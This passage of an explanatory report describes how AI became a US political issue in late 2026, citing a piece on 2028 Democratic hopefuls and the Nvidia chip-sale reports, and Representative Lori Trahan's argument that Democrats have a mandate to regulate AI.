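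AI was also growing as a political issue beyond data centers. Beeton (2026), in *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers*, argued that November's reports about sales of advanced Nvidia chips to suppliers of China's military had made the issue more important for likely Democratic candidates. China had been mainly a Republican theme on campaign websites in August, and the reports gave Democrats a reason to use it against a Republican administration.

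In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (1 December 2026), Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, argued that the midterms had given her party a mandate to regulate AI and that Democrats could not wait until 2028 to act. The 47 local measures put to voters were about zoning, construction and tax breaks, and none dealt with how companies should test AI models.
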